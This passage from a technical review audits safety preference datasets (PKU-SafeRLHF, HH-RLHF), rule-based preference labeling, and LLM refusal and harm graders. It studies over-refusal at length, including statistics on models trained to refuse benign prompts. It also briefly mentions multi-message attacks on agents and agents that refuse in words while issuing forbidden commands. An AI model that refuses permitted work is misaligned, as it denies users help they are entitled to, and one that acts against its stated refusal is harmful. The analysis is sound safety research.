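| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the last row contains inverted labels, about 140 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and 900 in HH-RLHF, or roughly 1% of everything graded. In nearly all the other discarded pairs, the two responses had the same grade.

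### Relative and absolute labels

The label "safer of the two" only compares two responses, so the chosen one can still be unsafe. Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note and a model writes two, one detailed and convincing and the other too vague to fool anyone. An annotator who has to say which is safer would correctly pick the vague one. If a developer then takes "chosen" to mean "safe", the training data will include a fake doctor's note as an example of the right response.

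PKU-SafeRLHF contains unsafe answers marked as preferred. In one pair that Ji and colleagues published, the user asks how to break into a government database. The annotators labelled both answers unsafe, at the highest level of severity, and still marked one as less harmful. Their guidelines required them to rank such pairs unless the two answers were nearly identical.

The consequences depend on how the developer trains. Some recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their own experiments, and the model then learns to imitate the fake note directly. DPO uses both responses. Its loss for one pair is

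loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one, π the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the starting one. β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two responses widens in favour of the chosen one. If both are fake notes, the model learns to prefer the vague note to the convincing one, and nothing in the loss compares either with a refusal.

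Ji and colleagues avoided this in their own training because they had kept the absolute labels. They trained a cost model, which scores how harmful a response is, to give unsafe responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores. They used those scores in reinforcement learning, and the trained models beat the originals on harmlessness in 86.5% to 94.0% of comparisons. Anyone reusing the dataset for DPO could also use the labels to drop pairs whose chosen response was marked unsafe, without paying for a new grader.

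The dataset had also passed sample audits. GPT-4 inspected 20% of the labelled data, and batches that scored below 80% went back to the annotators. A human team then checked 10% of what passed and required at least 85% to be correct. Finally, the researchers inspected another 5% to 10% and required more than 85% agreement with their own standards. These checks tested whether the annotators had followed the guidelines, so a batch could pass even if every chosen response was unsafe.

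Larger samples would not have helped. If 82.2% of chosen responses are unsafe, an auditor who reads three at random and asks whether each is safe has only a 0.6% chance of finding no unsafe response. It makes sense to grade both responses in each sampled pair on an absolute scale and report all four combinations, as in the table above.

Relative labels can be noisy even for their intended purpose. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that annotators of *BEAVERTAILS*, an earlier dataset from the same university, agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a response was safe, but only 60.91% on which of two responses was less harmful and 62.39% on which was more helpful. Coin-flipping would give 50% on either comparison. Annotators always had to rank harmless responses above harmful ones, so most of the disagreement about harm probably came from pairs in which both responses had the same safety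 label. Agreement in PKU-SafeRLHF was higher, at 82% to 88% between different groups of reviewers, but the annotators had seen GPT-4's suggestions first, which would raise agreement even if the labels were no better.

### What "rejected" means in HH-RLHF

Kumar and colleagues say that 87.2% of rejected responses were graded safe because "rejected" in HH-RLHF means less helpful. That is true of the helpful part of the dataset. When someone asks for a recipe, both responses are normally harmless and the worse recipe is rejected. Such a pair teaches a model nothing about refusing, but it isn't mislabelled, so an auditor should not count its rejected response as an error.

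The explanation fits their example less well. A user asks for the home address of a US senator. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. Chehbouni and colleagues list the same prompt among those from the harmless part, where annotators had to pick the more harmful response. If the pair comes from there, the annotator seems to have made a mistake under the original instructions too. The chosen response doesn't reveal an address either, so a grader could reasonably call both responses safe. We therefore can't tell from the table how many refusals were rejected in favor of a harmless but more willing answer.

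Combining the two parts also understates how often the chosen responses in the harmless part are harmful. In 2024 Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 chosen conversations from that part and judged 43.7% harmful, 44.5% unhelpful and 11.8% acceptable. If the helpful part contained no harmful chosen responses, the harmful share of the two parts combined in their usual proportions would be about 12%. GPT-4o-mini's figure of 6.6% is lower, but it covers only conversations with one user message and uses a different policy. The human labels were also uncertain. When the team labelled 400 conversations a second time, Cohen's kappa (on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.50.

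The unhelpful group matters for PiKacHHU because its responses will pass a grader that checks only for safety. The group includes responses in which the model fails to understand the question, repeats it or produces nonsense. Chehbouni and colleagues trained older, small models on the full HH-RLHF dataset and found that they learned to respond this way. One, asked how to terminate a contract, replied that it did not understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training only on the helpful part.

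### How far to trust the 82%

Kumar and colleagues checked the grader, GPT-4o-mini, against human labels, but not on the datasets it had been used to clean. Two of them labelled 200 responses that their own models had given to benchmark prompts, without seeing the grader's results. Its grades matched their final labels on 93% of the responses. They considered 13 of the 100 responses it had passed to be unsafe, and disagreed with it on only one of the other 100. If the same rate held for PiKacHHU, about 1,400 of its 10,931 chosen responses would be unsafe.

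That check suggests that the grader is too lenient, but a comparison with the original labels suggests that it is too strict. GPT-4o-mini marked about 90% of all the PKU-SafeRLHF responses it graded as unsafe. Ji and colleagues report that their own moderation model caught 94% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 7.65% of safe ones, and that 91% of its flags were correct. Together, these figures imply that about 45% of the test responses were labeled unsafe. If the test set resembles the dataset, and annotators always ranked safe responses above unsafe ones, then at most 45% of the chosen responses could be unsafe by the original labels.

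A difference in policy doesn't easily explain the gap. The original 19 categories include copyright, environmental damage and white-collar crime, which are not among the grader's four named areas, so one would expect the grader to flag fewer responses. It may have treated responses as unsafe because the prompts were harmful, or the half of the dataset it read may have been worse than the rest. Kumar and colleagues don't report a row-by-row comparison of its verdicts with the stored labels, which would have helped considerably to settle this.

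The problem does not depend on GPT-4o-mini. Chehbouni and colleagues report that 45% of the preferred responses were harmful according to the human labels in BeaverTails. It seems safe to conclude that a large share of the chosen responses in datasets of this kind are unsafe, but 82.2% is a less reliable estimate of that share.

### Whether the cleaning helped

Kumar and colleagues tested whether models learn safety better when training moves from easy pairs to hard ones. They trained three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on PiKacHHU with five different methods, using versions of the models with the built-in refusals removed. Ordinary DPO lowered the average share of harmful responses on three safety benchmarks from 85% to 23.5%, and their best method lowered it to 9.9%. The cleaned pairs clearly can teach a model to refuse, but without a run on the raw pairs we cannot tell how much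 of this effect is due to the cleaning. GPT-4o-mini also graded the benchmark responses, so any kind of harm it misses could have stayed in the training data and gone uncounted in the results.

The closest comparison is a further run on 45,175 pairs built from BeaverTails. After ordinary DPO on these pairs, the Llama model gave harmful responses 72.2% of the time, compared with 22.2% after training on PiKacHHU. For the Qwen model, the rates were 58.5% and 38.1%. The BeaverTails pairs may be noisier, as Kumar and colleagues suggest, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts and size, and the BeaverTails run used up to 50 pairs per prompt and trained each model only once. Each BeaverTails pair already matched a response labelled safe with one labelled unsafe, so absolute labels were evidently not enough by themselves.

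Cleaning removed 88% of the pairs, so it may also have changed the mix of topics. Malware and cyberattacks make up 2.1% of the prompts in PiKacHHU and 11.8% of those in the safety benchmarks. Cleaning may have created or widened this gap, but Kumar and colleagues give no topic breakdown for the raw pairs. To measure the benefit of cleaning, they would need to train the same models, with ordinary DPO and for the same number of steps, on 10,931 raw pairs drawn at random from the two sources in the same proportions as PiKacHHU. A third set, also matched to PiKacHHU by topic, would separate the effect of better labels from the effect of a different mix of prompts.

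## A rubric written as explicit rules, and where it met ambiguity and broken formats

An auditor who disputes a label in PKU-SafeRLHF or HH-RLHF can see which response the annotator preferred, but usually not how the annotator understood the request. Lyu and Rahmani's Symbolic Preference Labeling keeps this information. A language model records ten facts about a prompt and a response, and eight fixed rules turn those facts into a verdict. Anyone who disagrees with the verdict can look up the fact or rule behind it.

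### Ten facts, eight rules and five verdicts

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct records the facts. Six describe the prompt, and the model records these from the prompt alone. One is the topic, which can be benign, out of scope or one of eight sensitive subjects, such as self-harm or privacy. Three concern framing: whether the user explicitly presents the request as study or research ("knowledge framing"), places it in a specific past event or era, or wants it for a piece of fiction. The other two are whether the user asks how to do something ("specific method") and whether they ask for an ordered procedure ("actionable steps").

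The remaining four facts are whether the response mainly refuses, whether it gives useful content, whether it includes caveats, and whether it points to help such as a crisis line. No rule depends on whether the response includes caveats. Six of the eight rules fit in a table.

| Prompt | Response refuses | Response gives useful content |
|---|---|---|
| Benign topic | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
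| Sensitive topic, asks for a method or steps | Justified refusal | Harmful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, asks for neither, has one of the three framings | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, asks for neither, has no framing | No rule (one exception for self-harm) | No rule |
| Out-of-scope topic | No rule | No rule |

Under the seventh rule, any response that neither refuses nor offers useful content counts as "partial compliance", whatever the prompt. The eighth makes an exception for self-harm, where a refusal that points the user to help is justified unless the prompt belongs in the third row. Framing never excuses a request for a method, so a novelist's question about how a character would make a poison belongs in the second row.

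Two responses to the same prompt are then scored on a fixed scale, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response. Helpful compliance scores 4, justified refusal 3, partial compliance 2, unjustified refusal 1 and harmful compliance 0. The pair gets no label if the scores are equal or if either response matches no rule.

Mu and colleagues had divided the work similarly in 2024. Their grader judged short propositions about a response, such as that it contains judgmental language, and they combined the grader's probabilities into a reward using fitted weights. Lyu and Rahmani instead store a definite value for each fact, so a reader can work out the label by hand.

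### One pair from start to finish

In the first pair of the finished dataset, the user supplies a passage and asks for examples of boring and entertaining attorney advertising. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the candidate responses under three sets of instructions, which told it to be direct, cautious or extremely restrictive. The cautious response discusses the contrast, while the restrictive one declines to analyse advertising for legal services.

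Llama labeled the prompt's topic benign and its framing historical, and marked the other four questions about the prompt "no". It labeled the cautious response as giving useful content without refusing, and the restrictive one as refusing, adding caveats and giving no useful content. Under the first row of the table, the cautious response counts as helpful compliance and scores 4, and the restrictive one counts as an unjustified refusal and scores 1, so the cautious response becomes the target.

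This label would have stayed the same if Llama had classified the prompt as deception, a sensitive topic, because the historical framing would have put it in the third row. But if Llama had also recorded a request for a method, the prompt would have moved to the second row. The useful answer would then have counted as harmful compliance and the refusal as justified, and training would have pushed the model towards declining to discuss advertisements.

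### Where the rules are silent

Ten topics and nine yes-or-no facts give 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 possible combinations, and no rule applies to 476 of them, or 9.3%. Out-of-scope topics account for 384. The other 92 are plain questions on sensitive subjects, such as "Which painkillers are addictive?", where the user gives no purpose and asks for no method. The system abstains whether the response answers such a question or refuses it. People often ask questions like this, so counting combinations understates how much the gap matters.

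The published dataset can't show how often real responses match no rule. Lyu and Rahmani started from 481 pairs, and only 7 of the 836 responses in them matched no rule. But every pair had already received a label from an earlier recording of the facts, so the selection had removed most of the responses that no rule covered. Qwen wrote responses for 3,020 prompts, and only 799 of those prompts produced a labelled pair at that earlier stage. Many of the others were probably ties, since three good answers to an ordinary question all earn the same verdict. A random sample of the original responses would show how many were abstentions.

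Re-recording the prompt facts left 465 labelled pairs. Of the 16 pairs lost, 11 were ties and five included a response that matched no rule. A missing verdict doesn't show that a case is hard, because even an easy case gets none if no rule covers it. Hard cases still get confident verdicts whenever their recorded facts match a rule.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that ambiguity arises both when people write rules and when someone applies them, and that both kinds pass into the training signal. The 476 combinations come from how the rules were written, and they are easy to find because a program can list them all. A developer can then add a rule for plain questions. Ambiguity in applying the rules is harder to notice, because a model that chooses one of two reasonable readings leaves no sign that there was another.

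### How far the labels depend on the reader

Lyu and Rahmani looked for this second kind by giving the same definitions to two other models. When GLM-4.5-Air recorded the prompt facts, 409 of the 465 labels stayed the same, 46 reversed and 10 disappeared because no rule applied. With Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411, 396 stayed the same, 40 reversed and 29 disappeared. Roughly one label in eight to one in seven therefore depends on which model reads the prompt. Nobody has established which model is right in those cases.

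The models disagree about the facts much more than about the labels. On 2,572 further prompts, all three gave the same answers for all six prompt facts only 26% of the time. Llama marked 54% of the prompts as having knowledge framing, GLM 30% and Mistral 11%, although the definition requires explicit markers such as "for my class". Most labels still match because many of these facts don't affect the label. For example, framing makes no difference under the rules when the topic is benign.

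A direct grader disagrees with the rules more often. Lyu and Rahmani also had Llama read each prompt and response and give one of the five verdicts itself, with a one-sentence version of every rule in its instructions. Its verdict favored one response in 443 of the 465 pairs, and in 93 of those (21%) the rule-based label favored the other. The same model recorded the facts that the rules use, so the difference comes from the procedure and the instructions.

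The direct grader's verdicts also contradict one another. In 295 of the 443 pairs, it labeled one response helpful compliance and the other a justified refusal. Under its instructions, the first label means that the prompt calls for an answer and the second that it calls for a refusal. Its interpretation of the same prompt evidently changed with the response. Llama's earlier recording of prompt facts had a similar problem because its input included a response along with the prompt. In 291 of the 481 pairs, it recorded different prompt facts for the two responses. Recording the facts once per prompt removes the contradiction, but a single misreading then affects every response to that prompt.

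The wording of a rubric can also change a direct grader's verdict. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had models judge records of AI agents' actions against a written safety policy. They reworded the policy in ways that three annotators certified as preserving its meaning. The rewording flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the share that changed when they reran the same prompt. Moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect for three of the four main models.

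Weng and colleagues found that 18% to 43% of those flips fell on clear cases, where the strict and lenient human labels agreed. The rest fell on ambiguous cases, where the labels disagreed, and might be harmless because those cases could reasonably go either way. Half of their sample was ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the benchmark it came from, so the share of flips on clear cases would probably be higher in the full benchmark. Fixed rules prevent this kind of flip in the step from facts to verdict, but a model still has to interpret the prose definitions of the facts.

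Lyu and Rahmani's system can abstain from a verdict, but it must answer "yes" or "no" for each of the nine facts behind that verdict. A simple improvement would be to let the model mark a fact as unclear. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that forcing a rater to choose "yes" or "no" loses information when both are reasonable, and that a "maybe" option restores it.

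### Agreement with six people

Six people recorded the prompt facts for 200 prompts, and Lyu and Rahmani took the most common answer as the reference, leaving out ties. The table compares this reference with Llama's answers for the five yes-or-no facts. The fourth column, derived from the published counts, shows the agreement a program would reach by always answering "no".

| Fact | "Yes" from the raters | "Yes" from Llama | Agreement if always "no" | Llama's agreement |
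|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge framing | 29 of 172 | 64 | 83.1% | 78.5% |
| Historical framing | 8 of 191 | 14 | 95.8% | 96.9% |
| Fictional framing | 12 of 191 | 12 | 93.7% | 100% |
| Specific method | 103 of 175 | 110 | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Actionable steps | 30 of 182 | 73 | 83.5% | 76.4% |

Llama was weakest on knowledge framing and actionable steps. On both, it agreed with the raters less often than if it had labeled every prompt "no". Nearly all its errors were false positives. It found actionable steps in 43 prompts where the raters found none and missed no cases, and for knowledge framing it had 36 false positives and one miss. Cohen's kappa is 0.46 for actionable steps and 0.48 for knowledge framing, compared with 0.87 for specific method.

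The raters found knowledge framing hard too. Their agreement was 0.30 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters, and 20 of the 200 prompts ended in a tie. The forms may have caused some of this disagreement, since two raters had a single box for knowledge framing while the other four had separate boxes for education and research. The raters agreed about as well on actionable steps (0.45) as on specific method (0.46), yet Llama matched them far better on specific method, so disagreement among the raters doesn't explain its weaker result on actionable steps.

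These errors rarely reverse a label. The rules treat a request for a method and a request for steps alike, and Llama had recorded a method for 105 of the 109 labels whose prompts it marked as asking for steps, so changing "steps" from "yes" to "no" reverses only two of them. Removing knowledge framing reverses none of 292 labels, though it removes 61. By contrast, changing a benign topic to a sensitive one reverses 133 of 282 labels and removes another 53.

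An auditor with limited time should therefore check the topic first. Llama matched the raters' topic on 78.6% of prompts, but in 30 of the 40 mismatches it chose a category, such as violence, that the raters' form did not offer. Llama and the raters disagreed about whether a prompt was benign or sensitive on only 14 of the 187 prompts, and in nine of those the raters may have chosen "benign" because the form had no better option.

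### Eight broken outputs

In the human check, Llama's outputs passed the parser for 192 of the 200 prompts (96%). All eight failures came from the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm.

| Prompts | Valid outputs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, about self-harm | 14 of 22 | 36.4% |
| Harmless but likely to provoke a refusal, about self-harm | 19 of 19 | 0% |
| All others | 159 of 159 | 0% |
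| Total | 192 of 200 | 4.0% |

If failures occurred at random, the chance of all eight being in that group would be about 6 in a billion. In each failed output, Llama replied to the prompt as though a user had sent it. It declined to provide self-harm content and encouraged the person to seek help, and in two cases it added a list of crisis resources. These replies would be reasonable in a conversation, but they contain none of the six facts. All eight outputs stopped normally, well before the length limit, so a check for truncation would have passed them.

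The 4% average failure rate is a poor estimate for either kind of prompt. A developer labelling harmful self-harm prompts should expect to lose about a third of them (95% interval 20% to 57%), while the failure rate for everything else is probably below 1.7%. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. On 2,575 prompts from the pool that supplied the training data, Llama's output failed once (0.04%), so an auditor who tested the format only on that pool would have concluded that it almost always worked.

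Dropping the failures reduces the share of self-harm prompts in the human check that are harmful from 22 of 41 (54%) to 14 of 33 (42%). A model trained on the remaining data would therefore get proportionally fewer self-harm prompts that it should refuse. The loss is probably worse than these counts indicate, because the prompts that the labelling model refuses are likely to be the most explicit. An audit of the finished rows would miss this gap, just as it misses prompts lost during response generation.

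Lyu and Rahmani did not retry the failures or fill in default values. They also report each agreement rate with the failures counted as errors, which lowers the figure for topic from 78.6% to 75.4%. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) similarly keeps repetitive or uncertain responses in the denominator when testing trained models, but counts them as neither refusals nor harmful compliance, so the two rates need not add up to 100%. For training data, a developer also needs to recover the missing labels, perhaps by having people read those prompts or by trying another model.

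The failures did not damage Lyu and Rahmani's training data. All 22 harmful self-harm prompts came from a benchmark file outside the training pool, and the output was valid for all 356 prompts used to make their pairs. Only 10 of the 465 pairs concern self-harm.

### What the checks cover

Among the eight rules, 25 pairs have different verdicts. Lyu and Rahmani used a solver, a program that can prove whether two logical conditions are ever true together, to show that the two rules in each of these pairs never apply to the same facts. They also wrote the rules a second time without the solver, and the two versions agreed on all 5,120 combinations. They then recomputed all 465 labels from the stored facts and got the same results. These checks rule out contradictory rules and copying mistakes, which an auditor of ordinary preference data can rarely do.

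They don't show whether the facts are true. The six people saw only prompts, so nobody has checked the four facts about the responses against human judgement. When GLM and Mistral recorded those facts instead, no label reversed, but 35 labels disappeared with GLM and 42 with Mistral, mostly because the two responses now had equal scores. This is some evidence of consistency, although models can share a mistake.

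Even perfectly recorded facts would not distinguish harmful instructions from a safe alternative, because both count as "useful content". If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's house and the response explains how to reach a locksmith or the police, the rules call it harmful compliance unless the model also records a refusal. A response that mainly refuses but includes a dangerous detail counts as a justified refusal.

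Lyu and Rahmani also did not test whether people find more errors with the recorded facts than without them. People probably would, at least for misread prompts, because they could check six short answers instead of guessing at the grader's reasoning.

### The trained model

Lyu and Rahmani used DPO to train Google's Gemma-4-12B-it on the 465 pairs, repeating the run with five random seeds. They then measured how often it refused 1,319 hard but safe prompts and 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench. They ran a second comparison on the 443 pairs for which the direct grader also had a preference.

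| Training labels | Refusal of safe prompts | Refusal of toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| Rules, 465 pairs | 40.82% | 84.98% |
| Rules, 443 pairs | 40.47% | 85.01% |
| Direct grader, same 443 pairs | 45.58% | 84.76% |

Training on the 465 pairs cut the over-refusal rate by 4.37 percentage points, or about 58 prompts, and the refusal rate on toxic prompts by 1.13 points, or about seven prompts. Both changes are larger than variation between seeds and prompts would explain. The fall in over-refusal is expected, since a helpful answer is preferred to an unjustified refusal in 373 of the pairs, and a justified refusal is preferred to harmful compliance in only 90.

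The comparison with the direct grader is evidence against that explanation. The grader's labels favour helpful compliance in 430 of the 443 pairs and the rules' labels in 357, yet only the model trained on the rules' labels became less likely to refuse safe prompts. An auditor who counted the labels in the two datasets would probably have expected the grader's labels to reduce these refusals more. Perhaps a model learns more from examples of both when to answer and when to refuse, but the experiment doesn't test this.

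About a third of the 465 pairs use prompts from the main OR-Bench collection. No training prompt exactly matches a test prompt, but the two sets may be similar enough that the improvement would be smaller on other benchmarks.

The refusal rates come from a program that searches the first 400 characters of each response for eight patterns, such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". It would count "I'm sorry you're going through this" as a refusal even if good advice followed, and it would miss a response that simply changed the subject. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching of this kind matched human judgments on 90.0% of responses to XSTest, while the WildGuard classifier matched them on 96.3%. Errors of this size can distort a before-and-after comparison if they affect the two sides unequally. That could happen if training changes how a model words its refusals,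 and a change of seven prompts in 655 is small enough for it to matter.

The detector also doesn't measure whether answering a toxic prompt did any harm. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, gave 32 models requests to design toxins and screened the resulting protein sequences by computer. Ten models refused nothing, but the screening flagged from 0% to 24.4% of their responses as plausible and toxic, depending on the model. The seven extra toxic prompts that Gemma no longer refused might have received safe alternatives or real help, and someone would have to read the responses to find out.

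### A five-label rubric for agent refusals

In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) took a stricter approach to doubtful cases. They studied agents, which are models that act through tools such as a file system, under attacks that spread a harmful task over several innocent-looking messages. Format matters for safety here because an agent can write a polite refusal and still issue the forbidden command. To get training targets, they showed the model the whole harmful task at once, which makes the danger easier to recognise, and sampled eight responses for each of 55 tasks.

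A program first checked the format of these 440 candidates. It kept only those that ended the task with a properly formed "finish" action, included a message and took no other action. GPT-4.1-mini then gave each remaining candidate one of five labels. The label descriptions below follow the rubric's conditions.

| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Valid refusal | Names a risk that applies to the task and clearly declines |
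| Wrong risk | Declines because of a danger that the task does not pose |
| Not committed | Never clearly declines |
| Unsafe | Proposes or takes a harmful action, or claims to have completed the task |
| Ambiguous | The grader cannot settle on a label, or its output is invalid |

The "wrong risk" label covers a fault that the basic rubric would miss. If a user asks an agent to delete a company's records and the agent refuses because of copyright, the decision is right, but a model trained on that target may learn to look for the wrong danger.

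Dai and colleagues kept a candidate only if the grader called it a valid refusal with a confidence of at least 0.8. They then removed duplicates and allowed at most three targets per task, which left 52 targets from 28 tasks. After they matched these to real conversations and kept one target per conversation, 36 safety examples from 21 tasks remained.

Rejecting every doubtful case makes sense for a filter, because it is easy to generate another candidate and training on a bad target may do real harm. It is less useful for an audit, because labeling invalid grader outputs "ambiguous" hides whether the refusals were unclear or the grader was broken. Dai and colleagues also don't report how many candidates received each label. The figure of 52 in 440 is not a pass rate, since some valid refusals were dropped as duplicates or because they exceeded the limit of three.

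The filter also removed every target for 27 of the 55 tasks. Even so, when Dai and colleagues trained a small add-on for Qwen3.5-9B on the 36 safety examples and 20 harmless ones, the success rate of attacks fell from 59.0% to 6.1% in eight tool environments not used in training. They also found no needless refusals in 50 harmless tasks, which puts the upper bound on the needless refusal rate at 5.8%. They don't give separate results for the 27 tasks that lost all their targets, so we can't tell whether the model does worse on them.

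## When the grader is wrong: human checks of refusal and harm labels

Most of the pipelines described so far use a language model to judge which responses are refusals and which are harmful. Researchers have mostly checked such graders on the outputs of finished models, which were what they wanted to measure, but developers also use the same kinds of graders to filter and audit training targets. The exact error rates won't carry over, because they depend on the material, but the kinds of mistakes probably will.

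### Refusals that contained an answer

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models survey questions about values and requested answers on the surveys' numerical scales. The questions covered 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The researchers looked for refusals by using a program to search for stock phrases, then having Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, judge the full text.

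Three people read 500 randomly drawn responses that the grader had labelled refusals. By majority vote, 136 of the responses (27.2%) contained a substantive answer, and all three readers agreed on 130 of those. The readers agreed almost perfectly overall, so unclear cases explain little of the error. They also knew that the grader had labelled every response a refusal, which would tend to make them accept the label.

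The mislabelled responses followed a few patterns. Some models stated that they had no survey data, then estimated a number. Others declined to give a personal opinion but offered the requested value as an illustration. Models asked to answer as a resident of a country sometimes answered as an AI assistant, and the grader labelled this a refusal even when a number followed.

A written rule can settle many of these cases. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) instructs its grader to count a disclaimer followed by the harmful content as an answer. Without such a rule, the grader would label a hedged but useful answer to a benign prompt as an over-refusal, and a filter would discard it. If the prompt were harmful, the grader would label unsafe compliance as a correct refusal, and the model would train on it.

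Zahraei and colleagues extended the check with a rule-based screen. It flagged 138 of the 500 rows as likely mistakes, and the readers confirmed 123. It classified 345 rows as clear refusals, and the readers disputed none. The other 17 fell in between, and 13 of them contained an answer. The screen flagged 79,818 (36.5%) of all 218,901 responses the grader had labelled refusals.

That is well above the 27.6% it flagged among the 500. A gap this large is very unlikely in a simple random sample, so the 500 rows were probably drawn in some other way. The 27.2% figure may therefore understate the error rate in the full set. If the readers would also have confirmed 89% of the flags in the full set, about a third of the responses the grader labeled as refusals contained an answer.

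### Why the conclusion survived

Zahraei and colleagues used the refusal labels to calculate what they call the safety tax, the refusal rate on 29 sensitive questions minus the rate on 47 benign ones. When they relabelled the flagged rows as answers, the average tax across the 26 models fell from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points, and the number of models with a positive tax fell from 21 to 19.

Two models account for the whole fall. The tax dropped from 20.5 points to 1.9 for FANAR-1.9B and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B. Both tend to write long, hedged responses that go off topic. Those two changes alone would have lowered the average by 1.3 points, so the tax for the other 24 models must have risen slightly on average.

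An error in a third of the rows can have little effect on a conclusion if it affects both sides of a comparison equally. If a grader wrongly adds 5 points to the refusal rates on both sensitive and benign questions, both rates are wrong but the difference between them is right. The original labels were therefore good enough to show that models refuse sensitive questions more often, but not to compare FANAR-1.9B with another model or for a developer to decide which individual rows to delete.

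Because the readers saw only responses that the grader had labelled refusals, their check gives no estimate of how many refusals it missed.

### Two labels or five

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) checked the grader's verdicts on both refusal and harm. Two annotators labelled 300 responses from Arabic-capable models without seeing the grader's labels, and adjudication settled their disagreements. The annotators agreed on 89.0% of responses with two labels (refusal or no refusal), 83.7% with three and 78.0% with five.

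The five labels were effective refusal, mixed or leaky refusal, safe redirection, confused or off-topic answer, and response that helped with the harm. Agreement was somewhat lower than with a two-way label, but a two-way label would have combined different kinds of failure. Among the responses to harmful prompts, 44 were not effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 were leaky refusals, 6 were confused and 4 redirected the user safely. A developer who counted every failure to refuse as harm would have reported 44 harmful responses instead of 25.

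Qwen3Guard, the guard model that produced the study's refusal labels, matched the adjudicated labels on 88.7% of responses. The two people agreed with each other about as often, but Qwen3Guard's errors tended to be in one direction.

| | Qwen3Guard | Adjudicated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of benign prompts | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Refusal of harmful prompts | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Difference | 65.3 points | 53.4 points |

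The grader made the models look better on both kinds of prompt. Comparing two rates removed much of the error in the survey study, but here it adds the two errors together and exaggerates the difference by about 12 points. The harmfulness of the prompt may have influenced how the guard labeled the response, although Zbib and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The adjudicated figure of 76.7% still overstates refusal, because it counts any response that refuses on the surface. The published rates imply that half of the 300 prompts were harmful. If so, 115 of the 150 responses to harmful prompts refused on the surface, but 9 of those 115 leaked, so the effective refusal rate was about 71%.

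### Refusal and harm in a multilingual audit

In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked two people to label refusal and harm separately. They had translated parts of harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish and collected responses from four models. For the audit, they divided the responses into 36 strata, one for each pairing of a model with a combination of languages, and drew five or six at random from each, for a total of 185. The two people labelled these without seeing the model's name or the verdicts of the first grader, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, or the second, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash.

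| | Refusal | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases in the human reference | 164 | 15 |
| Agreement between the two people | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| First grader's agreement with the reference | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| First grader's false alarms and misses | 1 and 2 | 6 and 1 |
| Second grader's agreement with the reference | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| Second grader's false alarms and misses | 1 and 1 | 7 and 1 |

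The human labelers found harm as easy to label as refusal, but both graders did somewhat worse on harm. The first grader called 20 responses unsafe and was wrong about 6 of them, and it missed one of the 15 responses that were unsafe. These errors raise the apparent rate of unsafe compliance from 8.1% to 10.8%. With so few unsafe responses in the sample, the grader's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 70% to 99%.

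*Blind Refusal* (2026) found a similar pattern when two reviewers checked 200 items. The grader's labels closely matched both reviewers' on whether a model had helped, deflected or refused, but it labeled items harmful much more often than they did. Every item it labeled not harmful was also not harmful by the reviewers' consensus. A grader like that is useful for clearing rows so that people can concentrate on the ones it flags, but its raw count of harmful rows would be too high.

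Harm rates depend heavily on the choice of grader. In their pilot, Zhou and colleagues found that switching from the first grader to the second raised one model's unsafe compliance rate from 6.4% to 17.4%. They were studying the difference between translated and untranslated versions of part of the request, and the same switch changed that difference only from 11.5 points to 9.9. A developer who sets a limit on unsafe targets should therefore also name the grader.

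### Cohen's kappa and rare errors

The grader was wrong about 6 of the 20 responses it called unsafe, even though its overall agreement was 96%. Raw agreement makes a grader look better than it is when errors are rare, because most of the matches are on easy cases. This is why always answering "no" would have matched the raters so often in Lyu and Rahmani's check.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

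κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each assigned labels independently at their own overall rates. In the following invented example, a grader makes four mistakes in each of two sets of 100 targets.

| | 5 unsafe targets | 50 unsafe targets |
|---|---|---|
| Human and grader both say unsafe | 3 | 48 |
| Only the human says unsafe | 2 | 2 |
| Only the grader says unsafe | 2 | 2 |
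| Both say safe | 93 | 48 |
| Observed agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.92 |

In the first set, the grader and the human checker each label 5% of targets unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.58. Raw agreement is 96% in both sets, but the grader missed two of the five unsafe targets in the first and two of the 50 in the second.

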